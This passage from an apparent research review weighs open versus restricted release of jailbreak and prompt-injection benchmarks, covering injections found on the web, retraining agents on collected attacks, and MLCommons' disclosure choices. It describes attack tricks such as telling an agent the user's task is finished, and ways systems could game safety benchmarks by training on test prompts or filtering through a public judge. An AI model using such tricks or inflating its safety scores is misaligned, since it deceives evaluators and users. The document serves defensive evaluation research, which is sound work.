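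A patch may also block only the published wording of an attack. Damianakis and Psounis note that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly that prompt injection can be contained but not solved in practice. So giving defenders a few months' notice before publication would reduce the risk but not remove it.

No study appears to have measured how much a released corpus helps attackers. A direct test could ask two groups to attack the same current systems, giving both groups search engines and public tools but only one the corpus. The difference in their success and speed would measure the harm that publication adds. Without such a test, the closest evidence comes from scans for injections that people have placed online.

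### Injections on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their list of 3,963 suspicious phrases came from research papers, benchmarks and industry reports, with variants added. Two reviewers checked the matches, because many pages that contain such phrases are articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Adding results from two services that scan internet servers raised the total to 15,387 injections.

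Most of these injections had little to do with attacking users. Website operators had put about 80% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. The table gives the purposes the researchers identified in the full set, and an injection can have more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by asking for nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
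| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, a format that removes the signs that a line was hidden. Some of the rates for other formats were low because the pages were too long for some models to process, not because the models resisted the injections.

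Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. One template appeared 1,463 times on only two hosts, so some of the repetition came from within individual websites. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, which suggests that people copied it or used the same software.

This is evidence that people reuse templates, but it doesn't show that they got them from published corpora. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so whatever they found was bound to resemble published attacks, and they didn't trace where the templates came from. Nearly all the injections were direct instructions to do a different task, which anyone could write without a corpus.

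Google reported a similar scan in April 2026 that gives more direct evidence about reuse. It searched several editions of Common Crawl for common injection phrases, classified the matches with its Gemini model, and had people check the results. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But Google didn't find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Attackers apparently hadn't adopted those prompts at scale within several months of publication, at least on the public web.

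That is limited evidence against the misuse argument. The archive leaves out most social media, and an attacker targeting a particular victim would be more likely to send an email than to post a web page. Searching for common phrases can also miss sophisticated attacks. Google gave the 32% increase without the underlying counts, so readers can't tell whether malicious injections were common.

Other measurements also show prevalence or repetition without identifying a source:

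- According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.
- Signals Corps examined 217 million web responses from a later edition of Common Crawl, as ilSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* reports. Nearly 8,000 sites sent technical headers addressed to AI systems. Only some of them tried to manipulate the systems, and one was a trap set up for research.
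- Researchers found hidden text in about 1% of 196,682 résumés, according to *В 1% резюме нашли скрытые prompt-инъекции* (2026). Over 90% of it contained no direct command, only material such as extra skills and keywords. The researchers cautioned that some applicants may simply have used a résumé template that already contained the hidden text.

### What defenders gain

Published attacks also help defenders. Khodayari and colleagues could search the web with few resources because other researchers had published the phrases to look for. They suggest that defences could target the 54 common templates, although a filter based on them would catch only the kinds of injection their search could find.

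Developers can also train models on known attacks. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested how well this works in the experiment that Help Net Security describes. They ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The test used 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the original model.

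| Tool | Practice tasks broken | Working attacks collected | Worst result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. A difference of eight tasks in 40 could just about be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They attribute it at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse the trick with new wording. The model is then trained on thousands of versions of a few attacks and learns little about the rest.

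The researchers therefore built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made injections then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average in AgentDojo, while attacks that kept adapting for around 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

These results support publishing a varied corpus more than a large one. But the training attacks came from published tools rather than a released corpus, so a developer with enough computing power may not need other people's prompts. A public corpus would be more useful to small developers and to anyone whose tool keeps producing the same kind of attack.

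### How a benchmark loses its value

If a developer trains a model on a benchmark's published prompts, the model may learn to refuse those prompts without becoming equally resistant to others. This is contamination, and it can happen by accident, since developers collect training data from the same websites where researchers publish benchmarks. Suppose a model has learned to refuse a share *c* of the test prompts, and new attacks of the same kinds succeed at a rate *a*. Then

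measured ASR = (1 − *c*) × *a*

If *a* is 20% and the model has learned to refuse 80% of the prompts, the benchmark's ASR is 4%. The training may also have made the model safer in general by lowering *a*, but testers can't use the published prompts to measure by how much. They would need attacks the model hasn't seen.

Developers could also use a public judge to inflate their scores. McGregor, Lu and colleagues point out in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) that a developer with access to a benchmark's judge could build it into the system under test. The system would run the judge on every response before sending it and block any rated unsafe. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same response, the system would get a perfect score.

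Such a system might be safer, because the judge would catch many harmful responses. But the harmful responses that remained would be the ones the judge misses. Suppose that 20% of a system's responses were harmful and that the judge missed 16.4% of them, as MLCommons' judge did in its labelled sample. After filtering, about 3.3% of the original responses would be harmful and still get through, but the benchmark would show a rate of zero. The system would also block every harmless response that the judge wrongly flagged.

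Training on published attacks can also teach a system to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, which is one possible explanation for the negative Resilience Gaps in MLCommons' v1.0. An email assistant trained this way would score very well on published attacks, but it might refuse to summarise the caterer's message because of its fake system notice, and still obey the same order written in ordinary prose.

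The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH experiment shows that a defence can make an agent less useful. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags, along with the information the agent needed. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, it blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks. Maple and colleagues recommend reading resilience scores alongside a system's capability scores.

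### BenchRisk's longevity scores

McGregor and colleagues tried to rate how well 26 benchmarks guard against such problems, using a scheme called BenchRisk. While reading the benchmarks' documentation, they listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users and 196 measures that could reduce the risk. One of the scheme's five dimensions, longevity, concerns whether a benchmark will stay informative.

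Each failure has a severity *s* between 0 and 1, based on expert judgement, and a starting likelihood of 1. A countermeasure can reduce the severity by a proportion *m*ₛ and the likelihood by a proportion *m*ₗ. A benchmark that adopts it earns the risk removed:

points = *s* − *s*(1 − *m*ₛ)(1 − *m*ₗ)

Developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their systems to it. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8. MLCommons' AILuminate restricts such runs, which reduces the likelihood of this failure by 70%, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.56 points. The points for each dimension are then rescaled so that 100 means a benchmark has dealt with every known risk.

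AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52. The other 24 benchmarks scored between 0 and 28, including six that scored 0. The public version of ARC-AGI scored 9, which shows how heavily the scheme weights confidentiality. McGregor and colleagues explain that academics have strong incentives to publish their data, so the low scores reflect the benchmarks' purposes more than poor design.

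These scores record which protective measures a benchmark has adopted, many of which are forms of secrecy, so they don't show that secret benchmarks last longer. McGregor and colleagues looked for independent evidence by comparing how quickly models had improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, but they say that seven benchmarks are far too few to support a conclusion. Keeping a test private can prevent memorisation, but the test can still become easy as models improve, and models have since largely solved the original ARC-AGI puzzles.

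The ratings also involve considerable judgement. Five researchers separately scored one benchmark, and all five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53. People who worked on BenchRisk had also helped create three of the benchmarks, including AILuminate, the top scorer. They disclose this, and anyone can inspect the scoring rules, but an independent team might have weighted secrecy and openness differently.

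### Replacing the prompts

Instead of keeping one set of prompts secret for years, a benchmark's makers could replace it regularly. Zhang and colleagues designed Jailbreak Distillation for this purpose. The version for single messages works as follows:

1. Take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. Apply four published attack methods to each request, using four small open models as development models.
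3. Test the resulting prompts on all four models and count how many models each prompt breaks.
4. Select 500 prompts and use them unchanged on every system under test.

To make a new version, the makers run the process again and can use newer attacks or development models. Zhang and colleagues compared several selection methods for step 4. The table gives the results on ten models that weren't used to build the benchmark. "Pairs separated" is the share of the 45 pairs of models whose 95% intervals for the success rate don't overlap.

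| Selection method | Average ASR | Pairs separated | Requests included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Prompts that break the most development models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| Best prompt for each request, then the most effective of the rest | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% |

The most effective prompts don't make the best benchmark for comparing models, because scores bunch near the top if nearly every prompt works on nearly every model. Choosing prompts only by effectiveness also dropped more than a fifth of the requests. The method in the last row keeps every request and lowers effectiveness by only 1.5 points.

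Successive versions seem to rank models similarly. Zhang and colleagues built a second version that shared no prompts with the first, and compared how the two ranked the ten models. They disagreed on 4 of the 45 pairs, which gives a Kendall rank correlation of

1 − (2 × 4/45) ≈ 0.82

where 1 means identical rankings. Removing one family of development models changed the order of only two or three pairs, and doubling the number of prompts changed one.

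Success rates from two versions of a benchmark may not be comparable, even if both rank models similarly. Zhang and colleagues report how the rates changed when they removed a family of development models, but only for four models, none of which changed by more than 1.6 points. They don't report changes for the version with entirely new prompts. They also found that adding attacks and development models made the benchmark more effective, so a later version could be harder. A model with an ASR of 60% on that version might be as safe as one with 50% on an earlier version. Running some of the same models on both versions would show how much the difficulty had changed.

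It is also unclear how well new prompts would solve contamination. A model that had memorised the old prompts would lose that advantage, but one that had learned to recognise the four attack methods might still refuse the new prompts. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on one version and test it on the next. Doing that, and also testing the model on a version built with different attack methods, could show how much of its improvement came from memorising prompts, how much from recognising the old methods, and how much carried over to unfamiliar methods.

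## What do benchmark makers release, and what can outsiders check?

Makers of an attack benchmark can publish some of its materials and withhold others. These materials include the plain requests, the attack prompts, the code that generated those prompts, the tested systems' responses, and the judge and its verdicts. What the makers publish determines whether outsiders can rescore the responses, rerun the prompts or regenerate the attacks. An auditor can check more if given access to unpublished records.

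### Open prompts

Under the rules in Chao and colleagues' 2024 JailbreakBench paper, a team that wants to add an attack must submit its prompts. These go into a public archive with the responses, the judge's verdicts, the attack's settings and the number of queries it used.

The judge is public too. Chao and colleagues compared six candidates on 300 labelled examples, and Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 agreed with the human labels most often (90.7% and 90.3%). They chose Llama because anyone can download it, whereas GPT-4 was expensive to query and OpenAI could change it. An open judge is easier to exploit, so the rules forbid submitted attacks and defences from using it. The team may also inspect submitted prompts by hand and flag entries with many false successes. These checks should catch crude cheating, but a developer could still tune a submission against the judge in private.

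Chao and colleagues gave three reasons for releasing the prompts. The code for most jailbreaks was already public, so attackers could make their own prompts. Search engines could supply most of the information the prompts asked for. Developers could also train models on the prompts to make the models more resistant. Before publication, the team shared the prompts and results with leading AI companies.

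The second reason has probably weakened the most over time. It concerned 100 requests and the models of 2024, which mostly repeated what was already on the web. If a newer model can work out something that no web page explains, a prompt that gets it to do so could be more useful to an attacker than a search engine.

Within two months of the preliminary release, several groups, including the Google team behind Gemini 1.5, had used the prompts, the requests or the judge's instructions. The archive also preserves material that might otherwise be lost, since some of the websites where people shared jailbreaks have gone offline.

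Anyone with an archive of saved attack prompts can test a defence against them without repeating the original search. Prompts from the PAIR attack had succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-3.5. When Chao and colleagues replayed them with SmoothLLM, a defence that tests several randomly altered copies of each prompt, the rate fell to 5%. On Vicuna it fell only from 69% to 55%. Such a test gives little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

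PICorpus is just as open, but supports fewer checks. Damianakis and Psounis released the whole collection under the MIT licence, so anyone can copy, alter and republish the attacks, and nobody can take them back. The collection includes no responses or target systems, so other researchers can check it mainly by reading the attacks and disputing the labels.

A paper's account of what is public can also be wrong or premature. Hong and colleagues released the JailbreakDB prompts, but their paper presents an evaluation platform and leaderboard that, according to a footnote, "will be released soon". The first version of Chao and colleagues' paper said that HarmBench hadn't released its jailbreak prompts, but HarmBench's makers had put them online separately a few weeks after the HarmBench paper came out. Chao and colleagues later corrected the error.

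### Prompts behind a licence agreement

Users have to accept a licence agreement to get the prompts in SORRY-Bench (2025), which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. The March 2025 version has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. It also has 20 rewritten versions of each request, made by methods such as misspelling, translation, Morse code and role-play, making 9,240 prompts in total.

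Under the terms on the download page in April 2026, users may not share the dataset. The makers can require a user to delete every copy and confirm this in writing, and they can end the agreement at any time "for any reason or for no reason". The agreement includes a warning that the prompts may be offensive or unsettling, but no reason for the ban on sharing.

These terms give the makers a legal remedy that PICorpus's makers lack, but not much practical control, because somebody who ignores the agreement can still copy a file. The page showed 1,129 downloads in the previous month (one person may account for many), and checking that many copies would be difficult.

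The agreement hardly restricts replaying the prompts, since a second team can accept the terms and download them. But a team that publishes results can't attach the prompts. If the makers end the agreement, the team has to destroy the dataset and "related materials". That phrase might cover saved responses that repeat the requests, and nobody could rescore those once they were destroyed.

The terms also don't plainly rule out training that would contaminate the test. They forbid training models on the data "for any harmful purpose", but a developer who trained a model to refuse all 9,240 prompts could call that purpose harmless. The makers could reply that the licence covers only research and evaluation.

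### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons keeps much more of its v1.0 benchmark from the public:

| Part | Public | For authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The taxonomy and the categories covered | The names of the attacks, their settings and their code |
| Prompts | The pool of about 12,000 requests that supplied the seeds | The finished attack prompts, and which attack went with which seed |
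| Judge | Its stages, scoring rubric, rules for violations and error rates | The models in it, their instructions, and the thresholds and rules for combining their verdicts |
| Results | Each system's overall grade and Resilience Gap; averages over all systems for each hazard and attack category | Each system's results by hazard and by attack category; responses and human labels |

Maple and colleagues withhold the attacks because they fear misuse and contamination. They keep the judge's details private so that developers can't tune a system to the judge instead of the safety standard. JailbreakBench addresses the same danger with a rule against using the judge.

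Preventing contamination seems the stronger reason for withholding the attacks. MLCommons uses existing techniques, so it is mainly keeping secret which ones it chose, its tuned settings and the finished prompts. These would save an attacker some work but would be far more useful to a developer who wanted a better grade.

On its website, MLCommons explained the same policy for v0.5 by saying that it was "following cybersecurity norms". Those norms fit the policy only partly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave appeal to them to get jailbreaks reported and fixed, but keeping an attack secret doesn't fix anything by itself. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark also differs from an ordinary security report because it compares systems in public rather than describing a single defect.

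The two sides also criticise each other's approach. Chao and colleagues' complaint about results that outsiders can't reproduce could be made against MLCommons' v1.0. Maple and colleagues count open prompts and open judges as a weakness of earlier benchmarks and offer controlled access instead of publication, so what outsiders can check depends largely on who gets access.

### Deciding which results are too dangerous to publish

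Results can be sensitive even when the prompts are withheld. A table showing that one named model gave weapons instructions more readily than the others would help buyers avoid that model, but it would also help an attacker choose it.

Nobody can take back a published result, so Maple and colleagues judged each release by the worst harm it could realistically do rather than the typical harm. For each hazard, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, and whether the content has any lawful use. They also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether they mainly lack information or material resources. A model's answer could be decisive for an attacker who lacks only knowledge, but it adds little for one who already has the knowledge and needs a laboratory.

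The indiscriminate weapons hazard did badly on this test because its worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge is what holds attackers back. MLCommons therefore expects never to publish anything more detailed for this hazard than an average over all systems.

Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts favoured more disclosure here, telling MLCommons that results for each system would be valuable to organisations that respond to such exploitation. MLCommons expects to publish these results in future releases. The two cases show that the decision to disclose results depends on who could act on them as well as on the severity of the hazard.

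MLCommons also agreed, at a member organisation's suggestion, to publish a named system's results for a category only with margins of error. It couldn't meet this condition in v1.0. The judge's error rate was above target, and because the judge returns only a yes or a no, the margins would have reflected sampling error but not mistakes in judging. MLCommons therefore withheld each system's results for all eleven hazards.

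The sample was also very small. A system's baseline for one hazard rests on 24 responses. Even if none of them were violations and the judge were perfect, the system's true violation rate could be as high as about 12%, the 95% upper limit:

1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

A published figure of 0% for child sexual exploitation could therefore have falsely reassured readers, and MLCommons was sensible to withhold it. But MLCommons publishes the hazard averages without margins of error. These averages come from the same 24 seeds and the same judge, and averaging over eight systems removes only some of the error.

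Secrecy also affects which systems MLCommons can test. Testing a closed model would mean sending the secret prompts to the company that runs it. This is one reason v1.0 covers only open models, for which MLCommons could control who kept the prompts. The other is that some companies' terms may forbid adversarial testing. The v1.0 release therefore has no results for the closed products that many people use, although MLCommons plans to add them in later versions.

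Companies can sometimes also keep their systems out of the results. MLCommons lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, as missing from the French results of AILuminate, its test of plain requests, because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be left out. In v1.0, a provider could decline only if its licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did. MLCommons gave the developers 14 days' notice.

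### How independent is the review?

MLCommons says it keeps the complete evidence for authorised auditors and researchers. Maple and colleagues describe only one review of this evidence, in which a member organisation examined how MLCommons had implemented the attacks.

The review was worth doing, because a second team reading the code could notice, for example, that an attack was cutting off half of the request. But it fell well short of an independent audit. The reviewer belongs to the consortium whose benchmark it was reviewing, and Maple and colleagues don't name it or report what it found. Some of the benchmark's creators work for companies that develop models, including Google DeepMind, and two of the eight target systems are Google's. Because the reviewer is anonymous, readers can't tell whether one of its own systems was being tested, though this isn't evidence of favouritism.

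The review also seems not to have covered the part of the benchmark that most needed it. The biggest open question about v1.0 is how accurate its judge was during the run. To answer that, a reviewer would have to label responses from the run, not read the attack code.

To its credit, MLCommons reported that Qwen2.5-7B, one of the target systems, had helped to generate one of the attacks. Outsiders couldn't have discovered this overlap, because the names of the attacks are secret. For the same reason, they can't look for any similar errors it missed, so readers depend on MLCommons to find its own mistakes.

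Maple and colleagues write that verification should rest on retained evidence and independent review, not only on developers' own assurances. MLCommons could apply the same standard to its own work by appointing an outside reviewer, letting the reviewer decide what to examine, and agreeing beforehand to publish the findings. Maple and colleagues don't say who qualifies as an authorised reviewer or how a sceptical researcher could become one.

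### What each policy lets outsiders check

| Release | Rescore | Replay | Regenerate | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Yes, with the archived responses and open judge | Yes, if the model is still available | Only if the attack's creators have published their code | Anyone can read the archive |
| PICorpus | No, it has no responses | Only after rebuilding the task and system | Not from the corpus | Anyone can check the attacks and labels |
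| SORRY-Bench | No, the dataset has only prompts | Yes, after accepting the licence | Not from the dataset | Anyone who accepts the licence can read the prompts |
| MLCommons v1.0 | Authorised reviewers only | Authorised reviewers only | Authorised reviewers only | Authorised reviewers only; one member has reviewed the attack code |

Outsiders can check some things about v1.0 without any of these materials, so it is less closed than it looks in the last row. For example, the published error rates were enough to show that the judge's labelled sample can't be representative of the benchmark run.

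Outsiders could also build their own version of the benchmark. The taxonomy, the scoring rubric and the eight target systems are all public, so another team could choose its own attacks for each category, build its own judge and check whether role-play still succeeds more often than encoding. The same result would make the finding more credible than rerunning MLCommons' prompts could, because the second team wouldn't have inherited any mistakes in them. If the result differed, nobody could tell whether MLCommons had made an error or the two teams had picked different attacks.

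### Checking more without publishing the attacks

As a compromise, MLCommons already publishes part of its AILuminate test. In April 2025, MLCommons' *Technical Users* described an open set of 1,200 prompts with an open-source judge, a practice test that uses a random sample of about half of all the prompts, and an official test that uses the complete secret set and a private judge. Developers may use their practice results internally but can't publish them under the MLCommons name.

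Comparing a model's results on public and secret prompts can reveal contamination. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public prompts has probably trained on them. Splitting the prompts at random makes equal difficulty likely when both sets are large.

The jailbreak benchmark doesn't have this safeguard. Its attack prompts are all secret, but its seeds come from AILuminate's public practice set. A developer may therefore have trained a model to refuse those requests when they are made plainly, which would lower the baseline and could make the Resilience Gap look larger. MLCommons plans to take the next version's seeds from the secret official set.

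MLCommons could publish each set of attacks after replacing it. Outsiders could then check the original results by replaying the old attacks on the old models, which may still be possible years later for open models. Contamination would matter little for a retired test. But some attacks might still work on products in use, so a delay helps only if somebody fixes the weaknesses in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so MLCommons would have to send them the attacks before publishing them, as Chao and colleagues did. MLCommons has announced no release date. Maple and colleagues say that the v1.0 prompts will stay private until the benchmark switches to official seeds, but they don't say what happens to the prompts afterwards.

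For v1.0, MLCommons publishes only the averages. It could also publish the judge's verdicts without the prompts, in a table with one row per response. Each row would give a code number for the seed, the hazard, the attack category and the verdict. For the plain requests, the table would have 264 requests × 8 systems = 2,112 rows. Outsiders could recalculate every average and see whether a few seeds caused most of the violations. If the table also covered the attacked prompts, they could count how many refusals each attack broke and how many it added. They couldn't tell whether the verdicts were right. The table would also reveal each system's results by hazard, which MLCommons withholds. Even if code numbers replaced the systems' names, readers could probably identify them, because there are only eight and their overall results are already public.

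A **cryptographic commitment** lets outsiders check whether a benchmark's makers changed the test after seeing the results. Before the run, the makers can put the file of prompts through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publish the fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint, so an auditor who sees the file years later can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that it is the same test.

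If each prompt had its own fingerprint, the makers could also open a small sample for inspection. An auditor would choose 60 prompts at random, and the makers would reveal only those. If 5% of the prompts in a large set were defective, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The makers would have to add a secret random string to each prompt before hashing it. Otherwise, somebody could apply well-known attack templates to the 12,000 public requests, hash the results and look for matches.

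A commitment proves that a file hasn't changed since a certain date, but not that the attacks in it are any good or that the published results came from running them. Maple and colleagues mention timestamped submissions as a way to support reproducibility, but they don't report having published a fingerprint for v1.0. A fingerprint would have been useful because outsiders have only MLCommons' account of when and why it dropped the twelfth attack from the results.

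**Outside auditors.** Of these remedies, only an outside audit could confirm a score while the attacks stay secret, because an auditor with full access could rescore, replay and regenerate the results. It also requires the most trust from readers, who must rely on the auditor's competence and independence without seeing the evidence. Combining an audit with a commitment would reduce the trust required, because two auditors who disagreed could at least establish that they had examined the same test. MLCommons' arrangements allow for outside auditors, but the closest thing to an outside audit that Maple and colleagues report is the member organisation's review.

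### The international standard

A planned standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, could set common rules for this kind of testing. It covers the assessment of systems that generate text from text prompts, including by red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Singapore proposed it to make test results easier to reproduce and compare, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*.

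The standard isn't finished. In June 2026, ISO still listed it at an early stage, as an approved work item with a draft from a working group. DIN, the German standards body, gives September 2025 as the starting date on its project page, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*.

MLCommons took part in a joint expert contribution to the standard on responsible disclosure. According to ISO's summary, the standard will include guidance on interpreting results and documenting tests, but the summary doesn't cover who should be able to see the prompts. If the final text requires only good documentation, a benchmark could comply fully without letting outsiders replay any of its attacks.
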